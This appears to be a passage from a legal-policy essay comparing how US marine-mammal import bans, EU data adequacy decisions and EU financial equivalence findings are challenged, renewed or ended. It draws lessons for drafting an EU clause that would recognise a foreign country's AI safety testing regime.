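The agency wrote 67 pages for its next New Zealand finding, in March 2026. In *Hector’s Dolphin Defenders NZ Inc. v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, Choe-Groves (2026) refused in July to block imports while the new case continues. She asked whether the agency had considered the evidence and linked it rationally to its conclusion, a test close to EU judges’ manifest-error review. The agency had relied partly on non-binding policies and on bycatch estimates from 2021, but this time it had explained why. New Zealand had not changed its rules on the dolphins since 2020, so the litigation has so far improved the agency’s explanations more than fishing practices.

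The agency made findings for every country because of another lawsuit by the three groups, which the government settled in January 2025. That September the agency ruled on about 2,500 fisheries in 135 countries. It refused 240 fisheries in 46 countries, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations*, and import bans began on 1 January 2026. The findings expire at the end of 2029, but a refused country can reapply at any time. Ireland, Grenada and New Caledonia reapplied, and the agency lifted their bans in March 2026 after deciding they had dealt with its objections.

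Importers sued as well. The refusals threatened up to 89% of America's imports of pasteurised blue swimming crab, according to trade association figures in SeafoodSource's *US court dismisses NGO lawsuit opposing swimming crab imports*. The agency settled within a month and postponed the bans on crab from four countries. In May 2026 it approved three of the four countries and refused the Philippines. The campaigners then challenged positive findings for fisheries in eight other places, including Norway and the United Kingdom, in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

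### What the judges could enforce

These cases show that litigants can seriously challenge a finding about a foreign regime without relying on fundamental rights. The wording of the duty mattered a great deal. Section 609 used "shall" both for negotiating treaties and for banning shrimp imports, but judges enforced only the ban. A court could probably do little to enforce an AI clause that merely required the Commission to seek improvements from a failing foreign regulator. A duty to stop relying on that regulator would be easier to enforce.

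The default also mattered. If a country sends no evidence, its fish stay barred, so its government cannot keep the trade going by delaying. An AI finding could have a milder default. If the finding lapsed, foreign developers would again owe the full Article 55 duties but could keep selling in Europe, so the Commission would have less reason to fear letting it lapse.

Outsiders could check whether the legal test was met, at least for marine mammals. American law calculates the limit on annual deaths by multiplying the minimum population by half its maximum growth rate and by a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1. For 54 dolphins, with an assumed maximum growth rate of 4% a year and the strictest recovery factor, the limit is 54 × 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.11 deaths a year. Deaths up to a tenth of the limit count as insignificant. The agency's estimate for Māui dolphins was 0.056 deaths a year,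 which on these assumptions is within the limit but about five times the insignificant level. Campaigners could therefore say exactly what they thought was wrong. The judge still provisionally accepted the agency's explanation that New Zealand's goals were comparable in effect.

Nobody has a formula like this for AI. Katzmann also had an unusually easy case, because both sides agreed that gillnets were driving the vaquita to extinction, and no sensible reading of "United States standards" could allow that. An AI regulator's failure would rarely be so obvious before a disaster.

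American law also allowed the campaigners to sue. They had to show a concrete injury, and they did so through members who watched wildlife. Brit Rosso, who belonged to two of the groups, planned to look for vaquitas in early 2019. Members did not need to have seen one before. The government objected that Mexican fishermen, not American officials, were killing the animals. Katzmann found it likely that a ban would still help, because the United States was an important market for the fish and Mexico had improved its protection of dolphins and turtles after earlier embargoes.

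This would be hard to copy for AI, even in the United States. A group worried about an engineered pandemic has no member in Rosso's position, and a judge could call the fear speculative. The trade court's special jurisdiction also excludes embargoes that protect public health or safety, so the case would have to be filed in another court.

The worst failure was delay. More than half a century passed between the statute and the first full set of findings, and the government kept replacing findings while people were challenging them. The agency now calls the system resource-intensive and is considering changes to its regulation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Fish Import Restriction Rules Could Be Eased* (2026) reports that the agency has asked whether economic effects should influence its findings. If they did, importers' losses could help a country's fishing rules pass as comparable. Campaigners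 would then have a good argument, based on the vaquita case, that a regulation cannot override the statute.

### An organic drink and equal treatment

In the EU, a domestic competitor challenged the effects of equivalence. Herbaria, a German company, makes a drink from organic fruit juice and herbal extracts, with added iron and vitamins that do not come from organic farming. EU rules allow such additions in organic food only when the law requires them, so the Bavarian authorities told Herbaria to remove the EU's organic logo. The company invoked the principle of equal treatment, objecting that American drinks with similar additions could carry the logo because the EU recognised American organic rules as equivalent. Germany's Federal Administrative Court referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice.

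In October 2024, the Court of Justice held in Herbaria that imports that meet only equivalent foreign rules may not use the EU logo, which signifies that a product fully meets the EU's own rules. The equivalence finding survived, and importers can still sell such products as organic and use the foreign country's logo. Herbaria did not regain the right to use the EU logo, but its American competitors lost that right.

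A European AI developer could make a similar argument if it had to run evaluations that a foreign rival could skip. The argument still relies on a fundamental right, because equal treatment is in Article 20 of the Charter, but it applies to any subject and does not require anyone to prove a danger to life. Its weakness is that it compares the treatment of two companies, so the EU could satisfy it by excusing both from testing.

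### How environmental groups get into court

The Aarhus Regulation of 2006 implements an international treaty on environmental information and access to justice. It lets an environmental group ask an EU institution to review one of its own acts or failures to act for breach of environmental law. The institution must reply with reasons, normally within 16 weeks. Because the reply is addressed to the group, the group can challenge it before the General Court without meeting the Plaumann test. The legislature thus gave environmental groups access to the court without amending the EU treaties.

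At first the regulation covered only decisions about particular cases. The treaty's compliance committee found this too narrow in 2017, and in 2021 the legislature extended the procedure to acts of general application, though not to legislation. A group can request a review if it is an independent non-profit, more than two years old, whose main purpose is to protect the environment. It normally has eight weeks to make the request. Since 2023, members of the public can also request a review if 4,000 of them join together, with at least 250 from each of at least five member states.

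Groups have won cases this way. In 2018, the General Court ruled for the German organisation TestBioTech after the Commission refused to consider its health objections to genetically modified soybeans. In November 2025, the court ruled for groups that contested the Commission's practice of extending pesticide approvals past their expiry dates.

A new clause would be safer than relying on the existing regulation for AI, because the AI Act is mainly an internal market law and few AI safety groups exist to protect the environment. Someone could still try to use the existing regulation, since EU environmental policy includes protecting human health and an engineered pathogen spreads through the environment.

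### Drafting a clause for Arden

Suppose the EU wants to recognise Arden, the imaginary country whose agency tests powerful models before release. If EU legislators want the equivalence finding to be subject to real checks, they could borrow six mechanisms from these cases and from data protection.

Ordinary statutes would need written criteria to replace the essential equivalence test, which the Court of Justice derived from the Charter. An equivalence clause could require a regulator with the legal power to stop a model's release, tests for each risk named in the EU's Code of Practice, and access for outside evaluators. Judges could then check a country against each criterion, as Choe-Groves did with New Zealand. But lists go out of date, and a government can satisfy one on paper. Legislators could put the required result in the law and the technical details in an annex, though whoever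 updated the annex would then control much of the test.

**A duty to suspend** would serve the same purpose as the Commission's duty, under Schrems I, to keep checking a country and act if protection declines. The clause should say that the Commission "shall" suspend the finding if, for example, Arden repeals its testing law or its agency approves a model without the required tests. The triggers should be events that outsiders can establish for themselves, because in the vaquita case the government tried to make its duty depend on its own prior finding. The duty would reduce the Commission's flexibility, since it might have to suspend the finding for a good partner over a minor lapse in the middle of other negotiations. Giving Arden a short period to correct the problem would help, but an untested model could do harm during that period.

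Schrems's route through a national court has no fixed deadline. An expiry date would partly make up for the lack of that route, since each renewal would start a new two-month period for suing the Commission directly. It would also put the burden of restarting the arrangement on those who want it.

Very short validity periods would make findings harder to challenge in court. The General Court took two years to decide Latombe, so a one-year finding could expire before judgment. The court's rules let applicants redirect a case at a replacement decision, but only if the Commission replaces the finding before the end of the hearing. In those cases, the rules would avoid some of the trouble that arose over the Māui dolphins. Four years, as in the American system, is a reasonable compromise for assessing the law on paper, but may be too long for assessing testing methods that change within months.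 Legislators should also forbid extensions without a fresh assessment. The EU's recognition of organic rules in 11 countries was due to end in December 2026, but a year earlier the Commission proposed keeping it until 2036.

An independent opinion from the AI Act's scientific panel could take the place of the opinion that data protection authorities give before an adequacy decision, though it would not replace the independent supervision that the Charter guarantees. Advice alone can achieve very little. In 2017 the Marine Mammal Commission, an independent US agency, formally recommended an emergency ban to save the vaquita, and the government took no action. In the EU, however, the Pfizer judgment would make it hard to defend a finding that went against a negative opinion, even under manifest-error review. Preparing the opinion would take scarce experts several months, and a positive opinion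 would make a bad finding much harder to attack.

The right to an effective remedy helps claimants see the evidence behind a decision. Without that right, the clause should require the evidence to be published, including Arden's application, the number of models its agency tested and the reasons for leaving any out. The dolphin campaigners won in 2025 partly because they could cite New Zealand's answers against the agency. Some foreign governments might refuse to apply on these terms, and judges would still have to see the most dangerous test results in private.

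Finally, **a complaint right for the public** would substitute for the right that brought Schrems to court, which was to complain to a data protection authority. On the Aarhus model, an AI safety group or several thousand residents could ask the Commission to review the finding, then challenge its reply in the General Court. The right must cover later failures to suspend as well as the original decision, or it would be useless to people who learn three years later that Arden has abolished its tests. It would bring more litigation, some of it from rivals working through friendly associations. On its own it would do little good, because a group that gets into court still needs a duty and evidence to rely on.

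### What the legislature gives, it can take away

The Parliament and the Council could repeal all of these safeguards. If a duty to suspend threatened an important trade deal, for example, they could delete it as quickly as they passed the Digital Omnibus.

But repeal was not the main problem in the American cases. Congress left the marine mammal ban in place for half a century while officials postponed it by regulation. Judges could stop the postponements because the statute was still in force. A statute can therefore discipline the executive even though it cannot bind the legislature, and the Commission, an executive body, would make AI safety equivalence findings. Repeal would also require legislators to vote publicly, whereas a finding can go out of date if nobody acts.

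An international agreement could make repeal harder. The Aarhus treaty, for example, helped push the EU to widen its review procedure in 2021. A treaty could likewise guarantee that people can challenge findings about AI safety, but governments would have to agree on much more precise wording than the Council of Europe's AI treaty contains.

Much would depend on who wanted to keep the safeguards. American fishermen have an interest in keeping out competitors who do not follow the same rules, and domestic producers have joined environmentalists in defending the marine mammal bans, according to the Southern Shrimp Alliance's *Commercial Fishing Groups and Environmentalists Oppose Attacks on MMPA’s Import Provisions*. European AI developers might defend a strict clause for the same reason, but few of them are at the frontier. Far more European businesses use American models, and their position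 would be closer to that of the crab importers.

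## How data and financial findings have ended

Ending an equivalence finding disrupts the businesses that rely on it, whatever its legal basis. The Commission has approved US data protection three times, and so far only judges have reversed any of these approvals. In finance, where findings have no comparable Charter right behind them, the Commission has ended several itself, including one it used to put pressure on Switzerland. Despite misgivings, it has kept a finding about British clearing houses in force because European firms depend on those clearing houses.

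### Three American frameworks

The Commission adopted Safe Harbor on 26 July 2000, and it lasted a little over 15 years. Privacy Shield lasted four years and four days. The Data Privacy Framework dates from 10 July 2023, so it would have to stay in force until mid-July 2027 to outlast Privacy Shield.

| Framework | In force | How it ended | What the US offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | July 2000 to October 2015 | Court of Justice, Schrems I | Company promises, which the Federal Trade Commission could enforce |
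| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | Court of Justice, Schrems II | An Ombudsperson in the State Department, and limited rights to sue some US agencies |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | Still in force, with Latombe's appeal pending | Executive Order 14086 and the Data Protection Review Court |

The gap between the first two frameworks lasted nine months, and the gap between the second and third lasted almost three years. Data kept flowing during both because companies could use standard data protection clauses, in which the recipient promises by contract to protect the data. Relying on these clauses was legally risky. In May 2023 the Irish data protection authority fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for sending data to the United States under them, and ordered it to stop. The Commission adopted the third framework seven weeks later, before Meta had to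 comply.

President Biden had prepared the way by signing Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. Under the order, American agencies may collect signals intelligence only for listed objectives, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate for an approved intelligence priority. They may not collect it to suppress dissent or to give American companies a commercial advantage.

The order also created a complaints procedure. A European who suspects unlawful surveillance complains to a data protection authority at home, which passes the complaint to the US government. A civil liberties officer in the office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates, and the Data Protection Review Court can then review the result. The complainant does not have to prove that an agency collected the data, but never learns whether one did. The reviewers tell the complainant only that they either found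 no violation or ordered a remedy.

In *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, Christakis, Propp and Swire explain why the United States did all this without legislation. Ordinary federal courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury, which many targets of secret surveillance cannot do. A statute creating a special court would almost certainly have led to litigation over whether Congress could protect the court's judges from dismissal. Christakis, Propp and Swire had suggested in 2022 that an executive order and a Justice Department regulation would avoid both problems.

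### Whether the lawsuits improved protection

noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* calls the current framework largely a copy of the two before it. That overlooks the change in remedies against American surveillance. Europeans had none under Safe Harbor and only the Ombudsperson under Privacy Shield. They can now take a complaint to a body whose decisions bind the agencies, which Americans at home cannot do.

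These improvements also do not depend on the adequacy decision. The order's safeguards also cover data sent under standard clauses. Europeans can use the complaints procedure because the US Attorney General has designated the EU as qualifying for it. Christakis and colleagues point out that this designation would not lapse if a court struck down the framework over its supervision of companies. A lawsuit can therefore leave people better protected even if the finding that followed it is later overturned.

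However, the improvements are easy to undo, because a later president can revoke an executive order without Congress. Christakis and colleagues reply that the regulation behind the review court binds the executive, as the General Court accepted in Latombe, and that repealing it would require a public procedure and stated reasons. They rely on United States v. Nixon, the 1974 Watergate tapes case, in which the Supreme Court held the executive to its own regulation. These requirements make a secret or casual repeal difficult, but they would not stop a determined administration.

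But in April 2024 Congress renewed section 702, one of the surveillance powers that the Court of Justice had criticised in Schrems II, and widened the range of companies that must help intelligence agencies use it. By the Commission's first review that October, few if any Europeans had used the new complaints procedure, so there was little evidence of how well it worked.

The lawsuits did not cause every American reform either. President Obama restricted some surveillance of foreigners in January 2014, after the Snowden disclosures but before Schrems I. The litigation most clearly affected remedies, where the United States replaced the Ombudsperson with something much closer to what the judges had asked for.

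### Dismissals in Washington

Two American bodies were supposed to watch over Europeans' data. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board supervised government agencies and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervised companies, as Berin Szóka of the think tank TechFreedom put it in Biometric Update's *Trump’s firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks*. President Trump dismissed members of both bodies in early 2025.

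The oversight board lost its three Democratic members in January. That left one member, too few for the quorum the board needs to start new projects, according to Just Security, an online law journal. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law by firing them and ordered their reinstatement, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended that order in July. It then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the FTC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The appeal was still pending in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil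 Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the board members.

The FTC case was Trump v. Slaughter. Rebecca Slaughter was one of two Democratic commissioners whom Trump dismissed in March 2025, although a statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with Trump and overruled a 1935 precedent. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power, so the president must be able to remove its members without giving a reason.

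The Commission had described that statutory protection in its decision approving the Data Privacy Framework. By noyb's count, the decision relies on the independent FTC 259 times. On the day of the ruling, Schrems called for an "orderly" withdrawal of the decision. Withdrawal would let the Commission give companies notice, whereas the Court of Justice gave none when it struck down Safe Harbor.

Other organisations were more cautious. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a group of American and European consumer organisations, asked the Commission to revoke the decision "if necessary" (TACD, 2026). On 31 July Talus (2026), the chair of the European Data Protection Board, sent the Commission a letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, asking it to "closely assess" whether the ruling affected the framework. She did not ask for the framework's withdrawal but reminded the Commission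 that an independent supervisor is a key element of adequacy. PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt* notes that her letter has more institutional weight than noyb's because she speaks for every data protection authority in the European Economic Area.

The officials in charge of the framework responded at a conference in November 2026, which Duball covered. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said the ruling had no practical effect, since the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. He added that complaints rarely reach the FTC, because they go first to the company, an independent dispute body and binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission largely agreed. She stressed that the ruling concerned companies' use of data, not government surveillance, and that standard clauses and other transfer tools were unaffected.

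Klingvall's distinction is sound, and Christakis and colleagues support it with a detailed reading of the judgment. The Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who act as judges, and it did not question the executive's power to bind itself. The legal position of the Data Protection Review Court is therefore much the same as before. Christakis and colleagues take no position on the FTC.

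Greenstein's answer is weaker because an agency can have all its powers and still hesitate to use them against a company the president likes. That is why EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent, even when they supervise only private companies. In Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), Max Noll argues that adequacy requires an independent supervisor and that the FTC no longer qualifies. He suggests that the president could fix this fairly simply with an executive order restoring the independence of the FTC's work on European data, much as Biden did for surveillance complaints, but he thinks this is unlikely to happen.

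No court has yet ruled on the point. PPC Land reported in the summer that noyb would sue within weeks if the Commission did not act, but by November Schrems had not filed his complaint. The framework was still in force almost five months after losing one of its stated foundations. The Commission would have even less reason to hurry if it did not expect a lawsuit.

### Findings that nobody has brought down

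The Commission approved Switzerland's data protection law on the same day as Safe Harbor, and the Swiss decision is still in force after 26 years. The Commission reviewed it in January 2024, together with ten others from before the GDPR, and kept them all. Every adequacy decision that the Court of Justice has struck down concerned the United States, including the narrower one on airline passengers, struck down in 2006.

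Other countries may protect data better, or their intelligence agencies may collect less of it. But the difference also reflects who sues, since even a strong right can go unused for decades if nobody finds it worthwhile to invoke it. The Snowden disclosures gave Schrems unusually good evidence, and nearly everyone in Europe uses an American technology company. A campaigner with limited money would achieve much less with a case about Uruguay. When the Commission reaffirmed its finding on Israel in 2024, digital rights groups objected in a letter, which did not oblige the Commission to do anything.

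The United Kingdom is a useful contrast because its intelligence agencies are also powerful. The Commission approved British data protection in June 2021, a month after Britain lost the Big Brother Watch case over its earlier system of bulk interception. Britain had replaced the law behind that system by then, but a determined litigant would still have had some grounds to challenge the approval.

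The Commission gave its adequacy decisions for Britain an expiry date, so it had to reassess them. When Britain amended its data law in 2025, the Commission extended the decisions by six months to study the changes. It renewed them on 19 December 2025. EU Reporter's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025) states that the new decisions run until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years. They remain the only adequacy decisions with an expiry date, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU Santa delivers expected but still welcome gift of adequacy this Christmas* (2025).

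Officially, the renewal rests on a finding that British law is still essentially equivalent. A commentary from the University of East Anglia's law school gives a more political explanation, that both sides valued continuity and trust more than the freedom to diverge. The two explanations are compatible, since an expiry date makes the Commission examine the foreign law without making officials more willing to refuse a neighbour with which they are trying to improve relations.

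### Financial findings and the Commission's discretion

The Commission has made far more equivalence findings in finance than in data protection. By September 2019 it had made more than 280 equivalence decisions in finance, covering over 30 countries, according to *Brexit* (Watson, 2019). *The European Commission’s Equivalence Decisions for Third-Country Central Counterparties* (De Houwer and De Smet, 2025) examines how much freedom the Commission has in making these decisions by comparing those on clearing houses in the United Kingdom, the United States and Switzerland.

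The Commission may refuse a finding to a country that meets the legal conditions, and may later withdraw one it has granted. Under its policy paper, it may consider a country's wider policy priorities as well as the quality of that country's financial rules. In 2016 a representative of Switzerland's banks told a committee of the British parliament that applicants "really depend on the mercy, so to speak, of the Commission".

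De Houwer and De Smet nevertheless find the Commission strict about the rules that keep a clearing house solvent. EU law requires a clearing house to be able to survive the failure of the two members to which it is most exposed. Some American clearing houses had to plan for the failure of only one. After about four years of negotiation, the Commission recognised the American rules in 2016, on condition that each clearing house wanting to serve the EU wrote the stricter requirement into its rulebook. American regulators approve those rulebooks and can punish a clearing house that breaks them.

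The same method could work for AI. If a foreign law did not require tests for one of the risks in the EU's Code of Practice, the EU could limit recognition to developers that added the missing tests to their own safety frameworks. The foreign regulator would need the power to enforce those frameworks, because a company can drop a voluntary commitment at any time.

De Houwer and De Smet report no successful challenge in court to a financial equivalence finding. Drawing on earlier work by the legal scholar Callens, they conclude that the Commission's broad discretion makes such a challenge very hard to win. They complain that the Commission's political use of findings therefore goes "largely unpunished".

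### The Swiss stock exchanges

Since January 2018, EU law has required investment firms to trade shares on EU exchanges and similar venues, or on foreign ones that the Commission recognises as equivalent. About two weeks before the rule took effect, the Commission found that Switzerland's exchanges met all four conditions for equivalence: supervision, fair rules for listing shares, information for investors, and protection against insider dealing and manipulation.

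The finding was still due to expire after about a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017) shows why. When deciding on an extension, the Commission was to consider "in particular" progress towards a treaty on Switzerland's overall relationship with the EU, a matter unrelated to insider dealing. In the same month, the Commission approved exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia with no expiry date.

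The European Commission extended the Swiss finding once, by six months. Switzerland did not sign the treaty, and the finding lapsed at the end of June 2019. Benjamin Leisinger, a Swiss lawyer whom Watson interviewed, called the finding a "bargaining chip".

Switzerland had prepared a response, and from 1 July it banned EU exchanges from trading the shares of Swiss companies. Loyens & Loeff, a law firm, explains that the EU rule no longer applied to those shares once nobody could trade them on EU venues. European investors could therefore keep buying them in Zurich. Trading on the main Swiss exchange was about 20% higher in July than in June, although July is usually quiet.

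The countermeasure restricted Swiss companies, which could no longer list their shares on an EU exchange as well as a Swiss one. But the EU didn't get its treaty. Switzerland abandoned the talks in 2021 and wrote its ban into ordinary law at the start of 2024, according to SIF's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025). The ban on EU exchanges ended on 1 May 2025 because the EU had changed its share-trading law, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025). Switzerland was still asking for recognition when the ban ended.

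A court could probably have done little. Foreign governments can sometimes sue, since the Court of Justice accepted in 2021 that Venezuela could challenge EU sanctions. But the Swiss finding expired, so there was no withdrawal to annul. Switzerland or its exchanges would have had to prove that the Commission had a duty to renew it, and the law allowed renewal without requiring it. A well-drafted AI clause could prevent a repeat by listing the grounds on which the Commission may refuse renewal and leaving unrelated treaties off the list.

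The Commission has also ended financial findings for better reasons. In July 2019 it repealed its findings on credit-rating agencies for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, because the EU had tightened its rules in 2013 and those countries had not matched them. Equivalence is supposed to end when a country's rules no longer match the EU's, but in this case it took six years. The repeal caused relatively little disruption, because EU law also lets an agency registered in the EU vouch for ratings that its foreign affiliate issues.

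### Clearing houses the EU cannot do without

When Britain left the EU, one British clearing house handled about 90% of privately negotiated interest-rate derivatives in euros. European banks use these contracts to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. The Commission disliked depending on a clearing house outside the EU because, in a crisis, British regulators could have to choose between British and European interests.

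The Commission's dislike had little to do with the quality of British rules, which were still almost the same as the EU's. It made a finding that ran only until June 2022, to give European clearing houses time to build up their own business. They had not attracted enough business by then, so the Commission extended the finding to June 2025, and then to June 2028.

In the 2022 extension, the Commission cited an assessment that the costs of ending recognition would outweigh the benefits "at this point in time". The same assessment found important risks in continuing it, especially when markets were under stress. De Houwer and De Smet see both political calculation and common sense in the temporary finding. European banks have also lobbied to keep access to London because moving their contracts would be expensive.

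The expiry date has therefore not worked as the Commission intended. Officials must reconsider the finding every few years, but each time they face the same dependence. The EU has since tried to reduce that dependence directly with a 2024 law that requires firms with large positions to keep active accounts at EU clearing houses.

The EU also reduced the risk of relying on foreign supervisors. It divides foreign clearing houses into two tiers. Those that matter little to Europe's financial stability follow their home rules. The most important ones must also comply with EU rules, answer to the EU's markets regulator and give it documents and access to their premises. Both clearing houses in the upper tier are British. If one became too important for these controls to be enough, the EU could require it to set up inside the Union.

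*The role of the European Union equivalence regime in global capital markets* (Wang, 2026) contrasts clearing, where the Commission granted Britain a finding, with share trading, where the EU depended less on Britain and the Commission refused one. In finance, then, whether a finding survives can depend at least as much on how badly the EU needs the service as on how good the foreign rules are.

### Which ending would be most dangerous for AI

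If a court struck down an AI safety equivalence finding, Europeans would probably be safer at first, because foreign developers would again have to meet the EU's Article 55 evaluation requirements. The ruling would burden those developers and the AI Office's small staff, and strain relations with the other government.

The Swiss pattern would be worse, because it could end an arrangement that worked. Suppose the imaginary country of Arden met every condition but lost its finding in a dispute over fishing rights. Its government might conclude that good testing brings no benefit and cut the testing agency's budget. Other governments would notice too. But the EU would at least have its own checks again.

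The clearing-house pattern is the most dangerous for AI. The Commission would know that foreign oversight had become inadequate but keep relying on it, because European businesses could not easily replace the models. Meanwhile, nobody might be properly checking whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. The Commission would also have an easy excuse for waiting, since withdrawal would hurt businesses at once, while the danger might never materialise.

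The United States is the country most likely to put the EU in that position, and it has shown that it will use trade to attack European digital rules. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum against foreign taxes and regulations that burden American technology companies. The White House named two EU laws for scrutiny, the Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful online content. That August the two sides agreed to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" as part of a trade deal. Days later, Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and limits on American chip exports on countries that kept digital taxes or platform rules.

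The threats then became more specific. In November 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in EU digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

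None of this was about catastrophic AI risk, and the EU did not simply give in. The Commission fined Google almost €3 billion in September 2025 and Elon Musk's platform X €120 million in December. But if the EU had made a finding, American negotiators could ask it to leave that finding in place, which would be a much easier request than changing a law or cancelling a fine.

The evidence from 2026 is more ambiguous. After Trump v. Slaughter, the Commission had a legal reason to reconsider the Data Privacy Framework and a formal request from Europe's data protection authorities. It was still assessing the matter in November, when one of its officials defended the framework alongside her American counterpart. Duball's reporting does not show that trade threats explain this, and the Commission may believe its legal position is sound. The EU also postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but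 it blamed unfinished technical standards.

A good objection to the comparison with clearing is that withdrawing recognition should be much less disruptive for AI tests. When the EU stops recognising a clearing house, European banks must move their contracts elsewhere. But when it stops recognising Arden's tests, Arden's developers can keep selling in Europe if they do the EU's evaluations. Similarly, the Court of Justice could strike down Privacy Shield without cutting Europe off from American services, partly because companies could turn to standard clauses.

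The fallback works only if developers use it. They might instead withhold their newest models from Europe, at least for a while. Apple delayed several AI features there in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, and Meta withheld some models that year over what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. If hospitals, banks and software companies had built their systems on an American model, even a threat to stop updating it would put heavy pressure on the Commission. The AI Office would also need enough evaluators to resume the work, and it might have let them go once it began relying on someone else to do it.

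Legislators could reduce this danger by copying the two-tier system for clearing houses. The EU could rely on home supervision for foreign developers whose models are well behind the frontier and seldom used in Europe. For the few developers on which Europe depends, the AI Office would keep its right to documents, test results and access to the models, even while a finding was in force. This would save less work than relying on home supervision for all foreign developers, and some foreign governments would object. But the Commission would have its own evidence when deciding whether to withdraw a finding.

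### The case for political control

Many people would say that politicians should decide whether to rely on another country to prevent mass death, because this is a matter of security and alliances. The evidence may come from intelligence services that would never share it with a court in Luxembourg. A government might also have to suspend a finding within hours of learning that someone had stolen a model, and few courts work that fast.

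EU law partly reflects this view. The treaties give the Court of Justice very little power over the Union's foreign and security policy, although it can review sanctions against individuals. The reasoning behind Trump v. Slaughter is similar. Independent regulators do not face elections, even if they make a terrible mistake. As Christakis and colleagues describe the ruling's theory, voters can hold a president responsible for what officials do only if the president controls those officials.

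Leverage can also improve safety. If Arden stopped testing, threatening to withdraw its finding might be the quickest way to make it start again. Diplomats could also offer Arden six months to repair its law in return for inspections, which judges could not do. Strict legal duties might make the Commission reluctant to recognise any country, which would remove the incentive for other countries to build good regulators.

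These arguments strongly support letting politicians make the decision, and even more strongly support letting them suspend a finding in an emergency. They give much weaker support to letting politicians decide on any grounds they like. Using a finding to get better tests from Arden serves security, but keeping one to get lower steel tariffs sacrifices some security for trade. Decision-makers are also harder to hold accountable when voters cannot tell which they are doing. The Commission is further from voters than a president is, and an official who leaves a weak finding in place does not have to announce anything.

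The Commission was more honest in its 2022 decision on British clearing houses. It kept the finding for practical reasons, but published the risks alongside the judgement that ending recognition would cost too much. If it had to do the same for AI, leaving out the most dangerous details, it could still choose to keep relying on a weak foreign regulator. But the European Parliament would know about that choice and could ask what the Commission had received in return.
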